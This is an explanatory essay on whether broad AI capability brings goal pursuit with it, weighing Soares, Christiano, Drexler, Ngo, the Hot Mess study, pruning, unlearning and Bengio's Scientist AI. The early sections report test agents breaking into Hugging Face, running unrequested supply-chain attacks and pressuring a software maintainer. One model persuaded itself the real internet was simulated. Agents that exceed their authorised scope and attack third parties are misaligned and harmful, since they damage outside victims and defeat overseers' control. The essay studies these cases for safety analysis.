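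Two models whose training is known to differ took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents involved used an internal research model and about 5 per cent used GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model is comparable in scale to Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things. Its larger share is what one would expect if trained goal pursuit were the main danger. However, the percentages are shares of the agents that took part, not the rates at which each model's agents joined. If OpenAI had launched 19 agents with the research model for every one with Sol, agents using either model would have been equally likely to join. OpenAI had also trained the research model during the weeks when agents were already using the shared server to pass messages and reach the internet, so the model may have learned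 to use the server this way as well as to be persistent in general.

Anthropic's three models responded differently to signs that a target was real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four runs that the company was real and continued, in two of them because it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its program on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The newest model concluded that its target was real and stopped. These are single cases with different tasks, and Anthropic warns against treating them as a controlled comparison. They still count against a simple rule that newer and more capable models behave worse.

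AISI's later results point the other way. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) describes tests in which AISI simulated the whole environment. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. Without being asked to, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also hadn't been asked. Only some supply-chain attacks require deceit as well as programming, as the maintainer case did, so the rates alone don't show whether a hacking specialist could have matched them.

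OpenAI then shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI had already begun to release GPT-6 Astra. If the two models have much the same range of skills, as their names suggest, then breadth had little to do with OpenAI's decision to release one and shelve the other. But these decisions do not show that the newer model was worse. GPT-6 Astra had also gone outside its task in AISI's simulation, and OpenAI may have become stricter after the summer's incidents.

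### Strength, safeguards and the choice of cases

Strength could explain some of these differences even if the models did not differ in breadth or goal pursuit. The rates from AISI's simulation count completed attacks, not attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each attempted an attack in 40 per cent of runs. If Astra succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts and Sol in 16 per cent, the results would almost exactly match AISI's. The same results would appear if the models were equally skilled and Astra made more than four times as many attempts. Counting attempts would distinguish these explanations better than counting completed attacks.

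Safeguards matter more for judging the danger to the public than for comparing the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all switched off filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. Anthropic claims that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did, and METR thinks OpenAI's filters would probably have stopped many of the actions against Hugging Face. The rates in these tests are therefore a poor guide to how often customers' systems do such things. They are a better guide to companies' internal use of models, where similar filters may be off.

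The tests' design pushed models toward misconduct in different ways. Many ExploitGym tasks were impossible, and Anthropic's prompt was false. Some of AISI's prompts misled the agent into believing it had to go beyond its task to solve the challenge. In other runs, however, the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly and still took unsanctioned action, so impossible tasks do not fully explain the misconduct. Some agents in OpenAI's test could also run for days, which gave them far more opportunities to find a forbidden route than an agent that stops after an hour.

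The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were not 700 independent cases either. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined in, often because others were doing so. This high rate may reflect imitation as much as any goal that each agent would have pursued alone. METR's transcripts also come from agents that had found the board, usually while looking for a way to cheat, so they can't show how the other agents behaved.

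The published cases are also a selection. Anthropic looked for incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed one, and the two victims it reached had noticed nothing. On the day AISI published its findings, a second testing organisation reported further cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). More searching would presumably find more cases, and it might find different kinds of harm, because security software detects intrusion better than persuasion. AISI discovered the pressure on the maintainer only because the agent had sent data through an anonymity network, which set off an alarm.

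## Whether broad ability brings goal pursuit with it

The models that did the damage in the 2026 break-ins were both broad and persistent, so those cases could not show what either property does alone. If a broad model must also be persistent, no future case will show it either. Breadth and goal pursuit would then be a single risk, and the earlier table's cell for a broad system without goal pursuit would describe something nobody can build.

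### Steering past surprises

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares (2023) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute responded to people who thought that, because language models did not seem to want much, anyone who had predicted goal-driven AI should admit a mistake. Soares replied that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects. He thought that their apparent lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks were more or less the same fact.

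Soares reasons that surprises keep coming up during a long task, and a system that drifted toward a new target at every obstacle would seldom reach its original one. So a system that reliably finishes long tasks has to notice obstacles, find ways around them and return to the same target. He calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" because it describes what a system does and makes no claim about what happens inside it. A chess program wants checkmate in this sense, since it steers toward checkmate however its opponent plays.

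Soares has argued that a system can't feasibly avoid steering by writing out its whole plan in advance, because the plan would have to cover every surprise. For a project with 20 steps, each with three possible results, a complete plan would need to cover 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) sequences of results. A system that looks at each result before choosing the next step would make only 20 decisions.

Soares adds, with less argument, that the target may not be the one the developers intended. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans ended up wanting things like good meals and their friends' admiration, and later invented birth control. An AI that is very good at getting around obstacles and has the wrong target would treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle.

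Soares's argument concerns long tasks more than breadth. A model could be competent at a thousand kinds of short task, such as translating a page or explaining a contract, and never need to recover from a surprise. A chess program constantly recovers from surprises but can only play chess. So even if he is right, breadth alone does not imply goal pursuit. His argument still applies to a system that finishes many kinds of long task without help, and the harmful plans people fear from combined skills are long tasks.

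It is also unclear how strong his claim is. The title mentions only a correlation, but in the text he calls success at long tasks without more wanting "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". Systems that do this would be impossible if it were a contradiction, but if it were only a surprise, experiments would have to settle the question.

### A planner that only answers questions

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that Soares overstates the link between ability and goal pursuit. A system that is good at working out which action would best achieve some outcome X may not want X. If it answers just as well when someone asks about a different outcome Y, it has a general skill at predicting the results of actions and no preference for either outcome.

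Christiano pointed out that language models already suggest ways around obstacles when asked, and that a program that carries out their suggestions will often reach the goal. Such a system wants things by Soares's definition, but its user can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Christiano thinks arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. In his view, Soares's argument is persuasive mostly because it switches between these two meanings of "want".

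Another participant in the discussion described how training might keep long-term aims out of a model. In this example, a developer wants a six-month project done and has a person rate each hour of the model's work by how well it seems to serve the project. The model learns to take actions the rater will approve, as an employee may do each day's work well and leave the long-term plan to a manager. Such training might produce a less capable system, but nobody in the discussion could say how much less capable.

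The reply refutes the claim that a good planner must have aims of its own, but it does not show that wanting in Soares's sense is harmless. When OpenAI's agent attacked an internal server, it was trying to complete a spreadsheet that somebody had assigned. A different prompt would have given it a different goal, but choosing the goal did not let anyone control how the agent pursued it. A later review of Soares's post suggests that an AI could also want to act with integrity, and that this could outweigh its desire to finish the task. If so, a system could be very good at long tasks and still refrain from attacking the server.

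Christiano thinks a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of contexts is particularly likely to want reward, or something that regularly accompanies it. This would link goal pursuit to breadth that developers produced by rewarding a model in many contexts, but not to the same range of skills learned by predicting text.

### Where the system ends

Soares and Christiano can both be right about the same machine, because Soares's description fits the whole agent, while Christiano's planner could be the model inside it. The model returns text and stops, but the surrounding program keeps calling it, so the agent may keep pursuing one goal for hours.

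If a persistent AI system causes a bank to lose its money, the loss is the same whichever component made the system persist, but the bank's engineers need to know which one it was to choose a remedy. If the persistence comes from the program surrounding the model, they can make that program stop sooner or ask a person before each step. If training put the persistence into the model's weights, every product that uses the model may have it too.

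To help locate the source of goal pursuit, researchers could give a model a new target halfway through a task and see whether it abandons the old one, or run different models in the same surrounding program and compare them. PropensityBench came close to the second test and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro used the forbidden tool far more often than o3. The surrounding program cannot explain that gap, so at least some of the tendency to get past obstacles, or to break rules on the way, must come from the model.

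Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, sees no reason why the traits that make up agency must all belong to one neural network. A group of specialized networks could be much more goal-directed than any member. Testing the members separately would then miss this goal pursuit for the same reason it can miss the group's abilities.

### Broad knowledge in bounded jobs

Drexler uses his translation system to argue that broad knowledge does not require broad or lasting aims. The system stays within its job even though nobody has formally defined translation. Its training data, the score that training improves, and the limits on its computing resources shape that job. For other systems, developers can limit the system's purpose, scope of action, resources and side effects. A system that studies cancer, for example, might run experiments only in particular laboratories.

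Drexler also argues that training a system hard can make it more bounded. If the score includes a penalty for resources, gathering more than the task needs lowers the score. Suppose a finished task earns 10 points and each extra computer deducts 1. If five extra computers raise the chance of success from 95 to 99 per cent, they add 0.4 points on average but subtract 5, so training would discourage the system from acquiring them.

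This works only if the score accounts for the right expenses and harms. A score that subtracts the price of rented computing time but ignores damage to other people's computers would barely penalize breaking into them. Drexler's argument shows that broad knowledge and a bounded aim are logically compatible, but not that ordinary training of general-purpose models produces bounded aims.

In 2023 Drexler observed that language models acquire wide knowledge of the world with little or no practice at acting in it. This reassured him, because he considers training on particular tasks less hazardous than acquiring general skills through extensive reinforcement learning. But he was also concerned that, having learned to imitate all kinds of people, these models could readily act out the worst kind of agent, whether or not doing so served any goal.

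### How general training could produce general agency

Ngo treats agency as a set of abilities that a system can have to different degrees. They include planning, choosing actions for their consequences, keeping the same goals over time and caring about large-scale results. A calculator probably has none of them, while a satellite navigator chooses routes by their consequences to a limited extent. Ngo does not expect the whole set to appear just because a system is intelligent. He can imagine a model trained on text that answers questions no human can and still has none of these abilities.

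Some kinds of training might lead AI systems to pursue goals. In a complex simulated world, agents that think far ahead usually do better, so training favours them. Competition also favours agents that revise their plans when opponents interfere. The agents' goals could then extend beyond anything in training. An agent that always earned rewards by gathering resources might learn the goal of amassing as many as possible, and later pursue it in the real world. Humans are a precedent, since some try to influence events centuries ahead although evolution never selected for that.

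Goals can also stay small. A person who wants a coffee does not order ten to raise the chance that at least one arrives, even if they can easily afford it, because they are not trying to maximise that chance. Ngo is unsure whether training will produce small goals like this by default.

On this account, two models with the same range of skills could differ greatly in goal pursuit because one practised acting in an open-ended world and the other mostly learned to answer questions. Broad ability brings goal pursuit with it only if developers produce the breadth through training that favours agency.

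### Why companies may build agents anyway

Developers may choose that training even if they don't have to. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern compares tools, which only give people information, with agents, which act. He argues that people who ask for directions want to arrive and would rather not do the driving. People also slow a system down. If a human supervisor takes up half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. In chess tournaments where people and programs played as teams, human judgment at first helped the programs, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

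This argument is about what people will buy, so it could be correct even if it were possible to build a broad tool. Drexler doubts that competition gives people much incentive to hand over strategic decisions, but in 2023 he still thought someone would probably build general agents.

Gwern's other argument does not depend on the market. He claims that agency makes a system more intelligent, because a system that chooses which data to study or which experiment to run learns more from the same effort. An agent can also behave like a tool by taking no actions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. But the two could be equally good, and even a less capable tool could still have very broad abilities.

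His notion of an action is also very broad. It includes attention, which lets a neural network weight some parts of its input more than others. Language models use attention to produce every word, and this is very different from pursuing an outcome against people's wishes. So his evidence that "actions" improve intelligence is only partly evidence about goal pursuit.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes both kinds of claim. It argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that companies are trying to make AIs act as agents because customers want this. If the claim about customers were the only true one, a company or government could still decide to build AIs that don't act as agents.

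### Whether capable models fail consistently

A model that pursued a wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors are. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how far its results scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". This table applies the formula to invented answers to a question whose correct answer is 10.

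| Four answers from one model | Bias² | Variance | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 5, 9, 5, 9 | 9 | 4 | 31% |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 100% |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge and safety questions and on software repairs, using a version of the formula suited to each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but errors in the longer half were less consistent.

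Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions and somewhat less consistently on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers expect failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

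*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that this technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one. In the discussion of that critique, the Hot Mess researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated the implications for alignment. They also accepted that a broken model which always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent, but they defended their main finding about longer tasks. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experimental results also fit other conclusions.

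The measure describes only errors, which is a bigger problem for this dispute. In the version for software repairs, a model that passes a particular test with probability p has a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Its total error is 1 − p, so the share from variance is p. A model that passed 99 times in 100 would therefore score 99 per cent for incoherence on that test, even though it almost always reached its target. A model can thus have high incoherence and still want things in Soares's sense. Low incoherence does not show that a model has a wrong goal either, because a model that lacks some piece of knowledge may also make the same mistake every time.

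Consistency also depends on whether the system includes the program around the model. If that program averaged four independent attempts by the model in the table's middle row, variance would fall from 4 to 1, making the system more consistent than the model, but bias would not change. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that averaging reduces variance in this way, but warn that it is often impractical for systems that act in the world, because they cannot undo one attempt before making the next.

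Their tasks also had clear correct answers, so the experiments could not show what happens when developers reward the wrong thing. The researchers worry that consistent errors would dominate in that situation, and people who fear trained goal pursuit are thinking of the same situation. Some of the 2026 incidents look consistent in this way. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, repeatedly attacked the same company, although a false prompt had directed it at that company.

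### Predictions and tests

If Soares is right, models will become more persistent as they get better at long tasks. Agents can now work for days and force their way past obstacles, which fits his prediction. But Christiano also thought that more powerful systems were more likely to want things in this sense, so the change does not favour either view.

Christiano and Soares differ more over whether a model's aims will stay under the control of its prompt. In SchemeArena, adding a goal to the prompt greatly increased scheming, which fits Christiano's view. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on several unrelated tasks, but their targets came from the tasks. Jose and Stastny found that cheating on code tests carried over to blackmail and other misconduct, so reinforcement learning can produce a tendency that spreads to new situations. Neither of these last two results shows a model pursuing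 the same unrequested aim across situations, which would be much stronger evidence for Soares's claim about wrong targets.

The answer also depends on how much of an agent's ability at long tasks comes from reinforcement learning. One of Soares's critics conceded in 2023 that the separation between a harmless model and a goal-directed system would fail if most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning, rather than from imitating people or from how engineers designed the surrounding program. The direct test is to compare one model before and after that training, in the same program and on the same long tasks. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial agents because companies don't release the versions from before the training.

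In the experiments of He and colleagues, reinforcement learning on whole sequences made small models much better at long sequences. In OLMo, another small model, instrumental behavior had become rarer by the end of reinforcement learning. These results suggest that such training can build some of the skill that long tasks need without making a model more inclined to seek power. But they come from different models, and OLMo was not working through long tasks.

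Another critic of Soares gave a 70 per cent chance that by 1 December 2025 an AI would write novels that readers preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, he was 85 per cent confident that a model "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. Readers could judge the novels in a blind test, but he admitted he did not know how to define "tool-like" in a way Soares would accept. Someone else replied that the disagreement was almost entirely about how to define it.

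## What can be gained by removing skills or by removing goal pursuit

Developers can try to make models safer without agreeing on what counts as a tool. Those who think breadth is the danger could remove skills from a model or never teach them, while those who blame trained goal pursuit could keep the skills and change the training. How well each remedy works is evidence about the view behind it. For example, if nobody could build a strong narrow system, developers could avoid breadth only by building weaker systems.

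### A narrow skill that needs broader training

The models that are best at mathematics and coding can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) investigated whether a developer could instead train a network on one narrow task from the start.

The researchers used an artificial task in which they controlled how skills depend on each other. A network receives a string of 64 ones and zeros, along with four switches. Each switch stands for four positions in the string, and the network has to learn which ones. When one switch is on, the network must output whether the number of ones at those four positions is odd or even. When all four are on, it must do the same for all 16 positions together. The 16-position task is the narrow skill the researchers wanted, and the four smaller tasks are its components.

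Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks in equal proportion, 27 learned the 16-position task within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the 16-position task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples. The first group did better even though only a fifth of its examples came from that task.

This happens because the skills form a hierarchy. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, and a network that has found only some of the right ones still can't predict the answer better than chance. There are just 635,376 ways to choose four. Once a network can tell whether each group of four is odd or even, it only has to check whether the number of odd groups is odd. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the network's first layer learns the small groups and the second combines them. Networks with only one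 such layer learned more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded.

If real skills depend on each other in this way, developers may have to train a fairly general model to get certain narrow skills, and avoiding breadth would make the model weaker. But the extra tasks in this experiment were components of the target task, so the result is not evidence that a model has to learn persuasion to become good at chemistry. Michaud and colleagues also call their task fairly contrived, and note that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad collection of text.

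### Cutting down a general model

A developer could instead train a general model and then remove what it doesn't need. Pruning deletes the parts of a network, such as individual neurons, that contribute least to the wanted skill. Michaud and colleagues tried this on networks that had learned two unrelated families of odd-or-even tasks. The networks often used the same neurons for both families. After the researchers pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little more training could often bring back part of the unwanted one. The result depended on the network's random starting point, and pruning did remove the unwanted skill in some networks.

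The researchers got better results when, before pruning, they trained the network further on the wanted skill with a penalty that pushed it to use fewer neurons. They then could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to specialise in Python code. For a given model size and amount of data, pruning worked better than training a small model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model (distillation). Yet after retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. The model did not seem to have separate Python neurons that a developer could keep. They didn't test what else the pruned language models could still do, so pruning may have made them smaller without making them narrow.

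How well this remedy could work depends on why general models are general. If a model has learned many separate skills, developers should in principle be able to transfer a few of them to a specialized model. If a single algorithm produces all the skills, Michaud and colleagues think it could be hard to build a narrow system that is as strong as a general one. These possibilities closely resemble the "contingent" and "deep" worlds that Epoch AI described.

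### Removing one dangerous skill

Developers can also leave a model broad and remove only particular dangerous knowledge. They can filter it out of the training data or use "unlearning" methods to suppress it after the model has learned it.

Filtering training data has had more encouraging results than unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that removing text about biological hazards from a language model's training data made it more than ten times as resistant to later attempts to teach it that knowledge as adding safeguards after training did. Casper and colleagues reported the same year that the best unlearning methods withstood only several hundred steps of training designed to undo them. This weakness matters most for models whose weights anybody can download, because a user can do the extra training in private. Unlearning also tends to prevent some legitimate uses of the knowledge.

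Researchers don't know which other capabilities filtering can remove, and finding out is slow because each test requires training a model from scratch. Persuasion is probably much harder to filter out than virology. Most of the dangerous virology is in recognisable technical documents, but people try to persuade each other in novels, advertisements and ordinary letters, and a model that had read none of these would write poorly. Filtering also cannot stop a model from looking up the missing facts with a search engine or acquiring a skill later through reinforcement learning.

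Reducing the risk from combined skills may not require narrow models. In the hypothetical four-step plan, removing one skill from the broad system lowers its chance of success from 66 to 3.6 per cent and leaves its other skills intact. This benefit would be lost if someone else supplied the missing skill, which could be a criminal or another AI system in a group of specialised systems.

### A predictor without aims

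The most developed proposal for removing goal pursuit is the "Scientist AI" of Bengio and colleagues, from the same 2025 paper that warns about superintelligent agents. Its world model would generate possible explanations of the available data, and its inference machine would use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. If a biologist asked whether a compound would kill a certain bacterium, the system would give a probability, such as 0.3, and would have no goal that depended on what the biologist did next.

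The system would give each explanation a weight proportional to

2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the explanation is true.

Short explanations that fit the data well count most. Suppose two explanations have equal weight, and an experiment has a 40 per cent chance of causing an explosion under one and no chance under the other. The system should report a 20 per cent risk. Bengio and colleagues worry that ordinary training often lets a model settle on one explanation, which could be the one that predicts no explosion.

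They give several reasons for expecting such a system to be safer than an agent. It would train on a fixed set of data, so unlike a system trained by reinforcement learning, it could not improve its score by changing the world. Each well-posed question would have one correct probability, which leaves no room to choose an answer for its effects. The system would also keep no memory between questions. It would treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, not that it is true, so it would learn to explain what people say rather than imitate them, and might avoid picking up their aims.

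An explanation could still contain a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues reply that the agenda would make the explanation longer, and that ten extra bits would divide its weight by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This penalty helps only if the agenda does not make the explanation fit the data better.

### The formal argument, and what LawZero is building

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned the proposal into a mathematical argument. They consider a predictor dangerous if using it, even with a safety check on its answers, would raise the risk of some specified harm above a set limit. Their main result is

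chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Suppose untrained predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in 10,000.

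The argument for a tiny R is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, a predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users requires it to wrongly approve 100 replies to each user. If one predictor in 100 would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But the share is this small only because the example treats the mistakes as independent. If a single flaw caused all of them, the share would be one in 100.

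They argue that C should be small because training does not reward a predictor for the consequences of its answers. Neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors would disprove a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. The method for labelling text by its source exists only as a list of requirements, and they leave testing it to future work. They therefore explain how a system could have broad capabilities without pursuing goals, but don't yet give an example of one.

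LawZero, the Montreal organisation where Bengio and many of his co-workers are developing the system, first aims to build a more modest tool that could attach to other companies' models and act as a guardrail, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core parts of the Scientist AI. In a non-technical overview for LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say they want to pursue intelligence while limiting affordances and goal-directedness. They set no limit on the scope of the system's understanding, so they are betting that breadth is acceptable once affordances and goal-directedness are under control.

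### What the predictor's users could do

Bengio and colleagues warned that a user could turn a system without goals into an agent, and they admit that this applies to their own predictor. They also warned that people could use it to design biological weapons or write propaganda aimed at a particular group of voters. They propose having a second copy of the predictor check each question and answer, and withhold the answer if the estimated risk is too high. They add that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties. LawZero also acknowledges that the formal argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse. The researchers who have done most to design goals out of a model therefore agree that a broad system without goals can still be dangerous if people misuse it.

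The guardrail raises a similar difficulty. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor first estimates the likely benefits and harms, and other, partly independent controls can supplement its assessment. In the formal version, the predictor compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), with and without the action. If the action would raise the chance of harm from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3, and a guardrail with a limit of 1 would block it.

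Many small risks could still get through. Twenty actions that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.2 would pass separately, but if the increases added up, they would make the odds about 55 times as high. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a risk budget for the whole period of use. Their formal argument also does not cover the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, and the 2025 proposal requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks. So a company that wanted to guard a broad agent this way would need a second system about as broad.

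### One laboratory assistant, built two ways

A university that wants an AI assistant to help find new antibiotics could buy a general-purpose agent that reads papers, plans experiments, runs the laboratory's robots and answers email. To reduce the risk, it could instead choose a narrow agent that pursues goals but knows only chemistry and how to run the robots, or a broad predictor that has no goals and only answers questions.

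| What could go wrong | Narrow agent | Broad predictor |
|---|---|---|
| It hacks the booking system to get more robot time | Lacks the skill | Has no reason to |
| It invents a measurement to pass a quality check | Could do this | Should not, if its training works as intended |
| It runs a dangerous reaction to meet a deadline | Could do this | Cannot run anything |
| A chemist asks for help making a poison | Could help | Could help |
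| A novice asks for help with a theft that takes several skills | Could help with very little | Could help with most steps |

Removing either the skills or the goal pursuit prevents the break-in, because it requires both skill and persistence. The two remedies differ on three of the other four harms. Removing skills does nothing about misconduct that requires only the skills of the job, and removing goal pursuit does little about a user who has goals of his own. Neither stops the chemist, because the assistant needs the knowledge he wants in order to be useful. The university would have to rely on refusals, filtering the most dangerous chemistry out of the training data, or checks on the people who use the laboratory.

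The narrow agent could work through the night, but it could not repair its own software or write to a supplier. It might also be worse at chemistry if some chemical skills depend on wider training. The predictor would keep all its knowledge but need people to act on it. If the robots took a minute for each of an experiment's 200 steps, and a person spent four more minutes on each, the experiment would take nearly 17 hours instead of just over three. The loss would be smaller when choosing experiments. Bengio and colleagues describe how a predictor could favour the experiments likely to reduce uncertainty most and leave people to carry them out.

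They also suggest combining the remedies by using a broad predictor without goals to generate training data for narrow systems. These systems would inherit some of the predictor's ability to generalise but know only the relevant field. This could avoid the leftover skills that Michaud and colleagues found after pruning, because the narrow systems would never have had them. It might be less efficient, since pruning beat distillation in Michaud and colleagues' tests. A narrow system that was an agent could still learn the wrong goal within its field, and Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow systems might collude.

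### Rules for breadth and for single skills

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats breadth as a reason for regulation. It defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality" and its competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. A model falls into a stricter category, for systemic risk, if its capabilities are comparable to those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Regulators can also put a model in that category using other criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of tasks the model can do without further training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users.

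The criteria therefore cover breadth, affordances and something close to goal-directedness, but the Act gives no formula for combining them. The computing-power threshold is easier to apply, but it measures none of the three directly, and even a narrow model could use a great deal of computation.

Companies' safety frameworks mostly examine dangerous skills one at a time. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets separate thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets levels for each domain. Separate thresholds make sense for harms that need only one exceptional skill, but they could miss a model that is fairly good at everything. Suppose a company sets its threshold at 90 per cent success on each of the four steps in the invented plan. A model that succeeds 85 per cent of the time at every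 step stays below all four thresholds and completes the plan 52 per cent of the time. A model that succeeds 95 per cent of the time on one step and 5 per cent on the others crosses a threshold but completes the plan about once in 8,400 attempts.

Evaluators would have to test whole plans that cross domains to catch the first model. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues called for research on dangerous combinations, but the best-known tests still mostly cover one domain at a time. TakeOverBench scores each ability separately, AISI's simulated network attacks need only computer skills, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion alone. The clearest cross-domain attempt, in which Mythos 5 put pressure on a software maintainer, happened by accident.

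A test could simulate a network and a clerk who knows its password, which the model can get only by deceiving the clerk. Evaluators would measure how often the model deceives the clerk, how often it breaks into the network once it has the password, and how often it completes the whole plan. If it succeeded at the deception 80 per cent of the time and at the intrusion 90 per cent of the time, it would complete the whole plan 72 per cent of the time, assuming the steps are independent. A much lower result would mean that the model has trouble combining the skills. A company could then set a threshold for the whole plan as well as for each skill.
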